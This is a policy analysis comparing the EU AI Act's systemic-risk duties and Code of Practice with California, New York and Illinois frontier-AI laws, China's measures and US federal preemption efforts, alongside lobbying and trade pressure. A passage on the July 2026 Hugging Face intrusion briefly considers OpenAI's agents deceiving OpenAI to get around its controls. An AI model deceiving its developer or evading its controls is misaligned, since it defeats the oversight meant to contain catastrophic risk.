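Nemitz and Oueslati offer an explanation of how a company could use its access to get the Code changed. They argue that some people in the EU had made Big Tech signatures "the currency of the Code's success", so providers could demand a weaker text in return for signing. This explanation fits the Code better than it fits legislation, because a legislature does not normally need the agreement of the companies it regulates.

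Spending and meetings show that companies had the opportunity to influence the rules, though, not that they succeeded. SOMO puts the lobbying spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million in 2025, roughly a quarter of the industry total, though these companies also lobby through associations. A more serious problem is that searching for matches between lobby papers and final rules tends to pick out the requests that succeeded and miss those that failed. Of the eleven main demands that providers made about the Code in early 2025, the drafters met six fully or mostly, met one in part and refused four. That is a good result for the companies, but they lost on outside researchers' access, which they had called a red line.

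SOMO also overstates an earlier success when it claims that the self-regulation proposed by France, Germany and Italy prevailed in December 2023. The Act put binding duties on models, which the three governments had opposed. At the time, Corporate Europe Observatory more carefully attributed their proposal to pressure from Big Tech "and their own industry".

A third explanation is that Europe changed course for its own economic reasons. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* (2026) presents the retreats in Europe and the United States as part of a competition for investment. This accounts for events that American pressure cannot explain, including the French and German resistance of 2023 and the Draghi report of 2024. It also fits the breadth of the programme, since von der Leyen had told her commissioners to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%,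 and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms.

The United States still matters in this account, but as a competitor. Le Hénanff justified the delay by saying that America and China were leading the AI race. That argument did not depend on a threat from Washington or on who was president.

American and European causes are hard to separate because some of the "European" politics had American sources. SOMO notes that Draghi heard from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft while preparing his report, but from only one consumer organisation. European leaders also followed the report's advice selectively. ECFR points out that Draghi had blamed barriers inside the EU's own market as well as regulation, and that the EU had not prioritised removing those barriers. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Arthur Mensch of Mistral said in early 2025 that fragmentation and slow adoption of AI were bigger problems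 than regulation. A few months later he signed the letter calling for a two-year pause.

This objection weakens the competitiveness explanation but doesn't refute it. Draghi later credited the Code with clarifying what model developers had to do, and he called for pausing only the high-risk rules. If he had simply been repeating the American companies' position, he would have asked for a broader pause.

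The remaining explanation is that the EU was fixing rules that were unready or went too far. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), by a British law firm, calls the Omnibus "calibration, not capitulation". Standards were missing, national authorities still had to hire staff, and serious enforcement would have taken time anyway. For the Code, the argument is that new obligations need democratic approval. The German association eco argued that the Act already reflected an agreed balance of interests, so any additions should go through a legislative procedure. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic (2025) also wanted the Code to stay within the Act.

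This is a sound argument against giving thirteen appointed experts the power to invent duties, but it does not explain the choice of cuts. The final Code kept free access for outside researchers, which goes beyond Article 55, but dropped the SL3 minimum, which mainly defined the "adequate" cybersecurity that the article already requires. The lawmakers who had negotiated the Act also saw some of the cuts as narrowing the law. *The AI Omnibus*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, criticises the Omnibus for its weak evidence, rushed timetable and lack of a proper impact assessment.

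European politics and missing standards best explain the delay to the high-risk rules, and company lobbying best explains several changes to the Code. US government pressure may have contributed to some of the outcomes but is not the best explanation for any of them.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

American and European businesses often made their demands together. The ten associations that signed the May 2025 statement on the Code asked for a simpler, less prescriptive Code and enough time to comply. Three of them, CCIA Europe, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, have strong American links, while others represent Danish, Swedish, Italian and Polish business. If the Commission then gave companies a lenient first year, it was responding to European as well as American businesses.

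Even a signatory's nationality can be misleading. Allied for Startups, which also signed, says it represents start-ups, but SOMO reports that its funders include Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. The group denies that sponsors influence its positions. Counting it as a European start-up association would overstate independent European demand, but ignoring it would assume that start-ups have no complaints of their own.

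CCIA Europe was already attacking the Code before Trump took office, which suggests that the companies' demands did not depend on him. But the timing does not show whether the Commission took those demands more seriously once a hostile government backed them.

The Commission may also have given way without being asked. In an anticipatory concession, an official softens a rule or drops a case because of what Washington might do, so there is no demand to find and probably no document. Trump's memorandum of February 2025 gave the Commission a motive by threatening tariffs over fines he considered unfair. Nemitz and Oueslati describe something similar when they write that some in the EU sought signatures partly to "calm transatlantic woes".

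The drafters weakened the whistleblower commitment twice, although no known industry paper contains such a request. They could have been conceding to American pressure they expected, or they could have been shortening the Code. Anticipatory concession is a plausible explanation, but attributing every unrequested cut to it would mean finding American influence whether or not there was any.

Elsewhere in the Code, the drafters added firmer rules on the release of risky models between March and July and kept strong access rights for researchers. They probably would not have done so if they had been mainly worried about American anger. They were also independent experts who did not have to manage the EU's trade relations. The Commission is more likely to anticipate American objections in enforcement, where it has wide discretion and can avoid a conflict by waiting.

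Politicians and lobbyists can also borrow each other's arguments. When Meta's Joel Kaplan refused to sign the Code, he cited a letter from European businesses. A European minister who already dislikes a rule can warn colleagues that keeping it will reduce exports. The minutes would then list American pressure as a reason for the retreat, even though the minister already wanted it. Conversely, a government afraid of tariffs might talk about competitiveness instead because that is less humiliating.

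### Whether American hostility protected the rules

Open American pressure may have made the EU less willing to concede in some cases. A European politician who supports a delay for economic reasons can argue for it more easily when nobody can accuse her of obeying Trump. Once the US government publicly demands the same delay, agreeing to it looks like submission. If this hypothesis is right, the EU would be expected to defend the rules that the Americans attack most openly and make its concessions elsewhere.

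Some of the EU's conduct is consistent with resistance to US pressure. Regnier made his remark about third countries in answer to a question about that pressure. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, called Lutnick's offer on steel and aluminium "blackmail", a word that makes a compromise harder to defend. According to CEPA, the Commission opened three market investigations into cloud services under the Digital Markets Act the day before it proposed the Omnibus. The duties for general-purpose models also started on time, although the US letter had attacked them indirectly through the Code.

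In the Omnibus negotiations, Social Democrats in Parliament called the package unacceptable deregulation, and the negotiators restored the duty to register exempt systems, which the Commission had planned to delete. AlgorithmWatch counts that plan among the worst of the original proposals. Fear of looking weak toward the United States may have helped to restore the duty, but many of these critics would have opposed deregulation under any American president.

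In the trade agreement of August 2025, the EU promised to address American complaints about several of its other laws, so public pressure did not make concessions impossible. A simpler explanation for the schedule for models is that the Code was ready when the duties began.

Official statements are also weak evidence here because commissioners have every incentive to sound defiant in public, even while making concessions in private. After journalists reported the US letter, the Commission insisted that it would not back down, yet the final Code no longer contained the SL3 minimum. Public hostility could have protected the parts that newspapers were watching while leaving the technical wording open to negotiation. The dates fit this interpretation, but they do not show that anyone planned the outcome.

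Backlash may therefore have made a general pause harder to defend, but it probably did not keep the duties in place on its own. The Commission's handling of a first fine would be a better test, especially if Washington publicly threatened tariffs while the case was open.

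## The EU's place among binding rules for frontier developers

The EU's systemic-risk duties had no close equivalent when they began in August 2025. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) called the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models the world's first binding requirements for documenting models, evaluating their safety and assessing systemic risks. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier safety laws. Most frontier developers are American, and several have their headquarters in California, so they may find it harder to avoid enforcement by a state attorney general than by the EU's AI Office.

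### The rules side by side

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed both laws in mid-2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini finds that the Illinois act's core duties closely track those in the California and New York laws.

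The table compares these laws with the EU's duties, China's 2023 measures on generative AI services and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois | China | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Models above 10²⁶, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year | Same thresholds as California | Same thresholds as California | Generative AI services open to the public in mainland China | Companies that signed |
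| Duties before release | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Similar to California | Similar to California | Security assessment and filing for services that can influence public opinion | No binding duty |
| External checks | AI Office can test models, and the Code calls for outside evaluators | Company discloses how far it used outsiders | No compulsory audit | Independent audit every year | Authorities can inspect | External auditor by the end of 2026 |
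| Incident deadlines | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None specific to frontier risks | None known |
| Power to stop a model | Yes | None | None known | None known | Yes, by suspending the service | None |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by other laws | None |
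| Status in December 2026 | In force and enforceable | In force since January 2026 | Starts in January 2027 | Starts in January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | In force since August 2023 | Voluntary |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties. California also has rules on automated decisions that take effect in January 2027, but they are closer to the EU's high-risk rules than to its systemic-risk duties.

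China's measures give officials more direct control over releases than the AI Act gives the AI Office. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launch. But the measures deal largely with forbidden content, including political content, and have no separate tier for the most capable models. They also exempt models that aren't offered to the public in mainland China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there, so the measures hardly affect them.

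The White House accord covers American developers but gives nobody the power to fine them for breaking it.

### What only the EU has

The EU's regime is the only one of these that combines a duty to reduce catastrophic risks with a regulator that can test a frontier model for those risks and take it off the market. SB 53 requires a company to publish and follow a framework for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. But the company chooses the limits in its framework, so it can release a model that gives considerable help with cyber attacks without breaching the framework, if the framework allows it. California could act if the company made misleading statements about the risk, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a better safeguard.

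Companies set their own limits under the Code too, but the Commission can find those limits inadequate.

The EU's fines can also be much larger. Its maximum for Alphabet is more than €9 billion, while California's is $1 million per violation, which Alphabet takes in within about two minutes. A $1 million fine would not make a large developer delay a profitable release, though several violations could add up to more, and a company may fear a public lawsuit more than the fine.

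The EU's lower compute threshold, 10²⁵ operations, also covers more models. Soder and Prović reported in July 2025 that about 33 models had passed it, although the Code's drafters expected the safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies at a time. A year later, only a handful of models exceeded the states' threshold of 10²⁶, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm cites projections that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the difference between the thresholds should matter less over time.

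The states' revenue test will still matter, because a start-up could raise billions from investors, train a model above 10²⁶ operations and sell very little. In California, such a start-up would have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but would not need a safety framework. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no such exemption for low revenue.

The definitions of a reportable incident differ even more than the deadlines. California and Illinois count the theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury, while the Code counts it even if nobody is hurt.

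The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was clearly reportable under the Code. Under SB 53, it would probably be reportable only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could dispute whether the intrusion met each of these conditions. Illinois gives companies only 72 hours to report, but it uses the same narrow definition.

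### Where the states ask for more

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed the state's rules and their own frameworks. Neither the AI Act nor the Code requires an annual independent audit. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay may not depend on the result. It must see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

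Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315 as a move from documenting risk management to proving that it works, and compares it with the audits in the EU's Digital Services Act. That act requires outside audits of large online platforms, but the EU does not require them of frontier developers.

An Illinois auditor will check procedures, so a company could pass by carefully following a weak framework. The Code's external evaluators test the model, but they don't check whether the company kept the rest of its promises. A developer operating in both Illinois and the EU will face both kinds of check, unless it uses one of the Code's exceptions.

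The states also require developers to publish more. SB 53 makes large developers publish their whole framework, apart from justified redactions. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the Code's much weaker publication rules as a serious limit on public scrutiny. Some of the best public information about a model sold in Europe may therefore be available because Californian law requires it.

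California also requires more than the EU on internal use. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Illinois imposes a similar duty. California can therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model before the AI Office, which normally has to wait for the Model Report, but California receives only a summary and cannot restrict the model.

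California also gives whistleblowers stronger protection than the Code does. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety. Once such an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

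The law protects an engineer in San Francisco who reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list foreign regulators, so she might not be protected if she reported only to the AI Office.

### How far the EU's rules influence conduct elsewhere

Scholars use the term "Brussels effect" when companies adopt EU rules worldwide because a single standard is cheaper than several. The Code will probably have this effect because, as CSET points out, training a model above the EU threshold is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to build a separate one for Europe. If the developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities and fixes a problem before release, users in Brazil or Japan benefit as well.

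Other parts of the Code don't spread beyond the EU as easily. A company can report incidents to Brussels without telling governments elsewhere, or remove a feature only for European users.

Soder and Prović doubt that the Code mainly exports European rules. They point out that the G7's Hiroshima process, British guidance and the voluntary commitments developers made in Seoul in 2024 already included similar elements, such as evaluations, cybersecurity and outside scrutiny. In their view, the Code makes these norms more precise and gives them legal weight.

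OpenAI and Anthropic said the Code resembled their existing policies. SB 53 also grew out of company practice, since the legislature found that the major developers had already established safety frameworks voluntarily. Similarities between the Code and the state laws may therefore come from this common source, and do not prove that the states copied the EU.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill also known as SB 3444, borrows most clearly from the EU. A developer could meet its requirements by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, or by agreeing to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which is the basis for the Code. In return, the developer would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill would have turned the EU's standard into a defence against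 American lawsuits, which supporters of a strict Code probably would not have wanted.

SB 315, which Illinois enacted, has an interoperability clause that recognizes federal incident-reporting rules at least as strict as the state's. SB 53 has a similar clause. Neither clause extends this recognition to the EU's rules.

Companies can also respond to European rules by keeping products out of the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, almost four months after launching it in the United States and Britain. In September 2024 Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could process images. Both cases came before the systemic-risk duties applied, and in both the main dispute was about data protection. They show that developers are willing to withhold products from Europe, but not that the systemic-risk duties cause this.

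Withholding a dangerous model from the EU would also only partly protect Europeans. A model sold only in America could still help someone there attack a European hospital, and the EU would have much less legal control over its developer.

### Dependence in both directions

The EU's main source of power is access to its market. Europe also has ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Restricting exports of these machines to the United States would be an extreme step, though, and would also hurt ASML and Europe's chip supply.

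Europe depends on the United States for most leading models and much of its computing power and defence. When von der Leyen set out her plans for shaping the AI race in September 2026, sceptical members of Parliament pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

After EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November, von der Leyen estimated that "tech sovereignty" would take at least €500 billion in investment. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* (2026) reports that the EU is mobilising about €30 billion for seven AI gigafactories, large computing centres for training models. That is about 6% of her estimate, though the two figures cover different things. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

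She also said that 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. Dependence on American models makes a recall the hardest power for the EU to use. If the Commission withdrew a leading American model, European companies that had built products on it would have to replace it at short notice. American firms would lose revenue, but some European customers might lose a service they could not easily buy elsewhere. A fine or an order for better safeguards would harm Europe less, so the Commission is more likely to use those powers first.

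The leaders who met in Dublin also discussed sanctions on Russia and peace negotiations for Ukraine, where European governments want American support. A commissioner deciding on a penalty for OpenAI could not be sure that the US government would keep those issues separate from AI regulation. American developers also have reason to avoid a confrontation, because withdrawing completely from the EU would leave the market to their competitors.

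### Washington's attempts to override the states

The states have faced more formal opposition from Washington than the EU has. A 2025 budget bill would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. In December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with laws the administration considers "onerous".

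Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws.

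Colorado had already replaced its AI law in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. Like the EU's high-risk rules, the original law mainly covered AI used in sensitive decisions such as hiring. Colorado and the EU both eased these rules, while the frontier duties in California and the EU took effect as planned. This may be because hiring and lending rules affect many more businesses and so have more opponents.

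In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). In July, they introduced a narrower bill (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It covers only developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

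The bill would also require independent audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover a model's development and internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would therefore apply before a model goes on the market, when the AI Office's powers are most open to challenge. If Congress passed the bill, the EU would no longer be the only one of these regimes whose frontier-safety regulator could stop an American model.

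### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Two weeks later, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws.

The industry still wants a single standard. CCIA, whose European branch asked for a delay to the AI Act, estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States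 Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, replied that even a three-year freeze would be "a lifetime in AI".

Some developers have also asked for federal rules. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation, Reuters reported. Developers can support a federal law while opposing the state laws, since it could replace them. How strict such a law would be matters more than whether the companies support one in principle.

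New federal rules are still unlikely to come quickly. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to favour light regulation.

Congress can still use its oversight powers. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026), senior House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. From January, their party can back such requests with subpoenas. American lawmakers could then obtain information about incidents without passing a law, much as the AI Office does with its requests for information.

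### The EU's renewed push for a global agreement

In September 2026 von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used similar words in an essay a few days earlier.

After the midterms, the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that a weaker Trump and public anger at technology companies would help. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but expected it to take time. Virkkunen said the EU was also working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The think tanks that wrote to EU leaders in November want them to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

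An agreement would address one of the main American complaints, that the EU imposes its own rules on foreign companies. It would also leave the EU less isolated when enforcing those rules, because Washington could hardly call a European request for test results unfair if it had accepted the same standard.

But the election result helps the EU less than its leaders might hope, because the president conducts American foreign policy and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. The United States has already declined to join the other G7 countries in a statement on testing advanced models. Congress could bring American law closer to the EU's by passing a bill like the FRONTIER Act, but Trump would have to sign it or both chambers would have to override his veto.

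### Whether the EU is still the main binding regime

The EU still clearly has the stronger rules on paper, because it can require developers to make a model safer, while US states mostly require them to disclose what they have decided to do. New York's and Illinois' laws have not yet taken effect, and neither would allow a fine large enough to matter to a company such as Google.

The argument against the EU's lead is that its law may not change much in practice. As far as is known, the AI Office has only asked questions, and Meta has not signed the Code. Washington can also put pressure on the Commission through trade and defence, which would be much harder to use against California.

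The American laws have a practical advantage because a company can delay a model in Europe but is unlikely to withhold one from California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have therefore in effect created a national standard. Crowell & Moring add that the laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in those states. Breaches of the American laws may also be easier to prove, because anyone can see whether a company has published its framework, while the Commission may need months of testing to show that a safeguard is inadequate.

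This argument is strongest for transparency. It is weaker for control over dangerous models, where the states have no substitute for the EU's powers, even though the EU has hardly used them. The requests sent since August also had practical force, because American companies had to answer them or risk a fine. The EU therefore remains the main binding regime, but its lead in practice is much smaller than its lead in legal powers. Its practical lead could shrink further from 2028, when Illinois' auditors start examining the largest developers every year, if the AI Office has still not evaluated a model by then.
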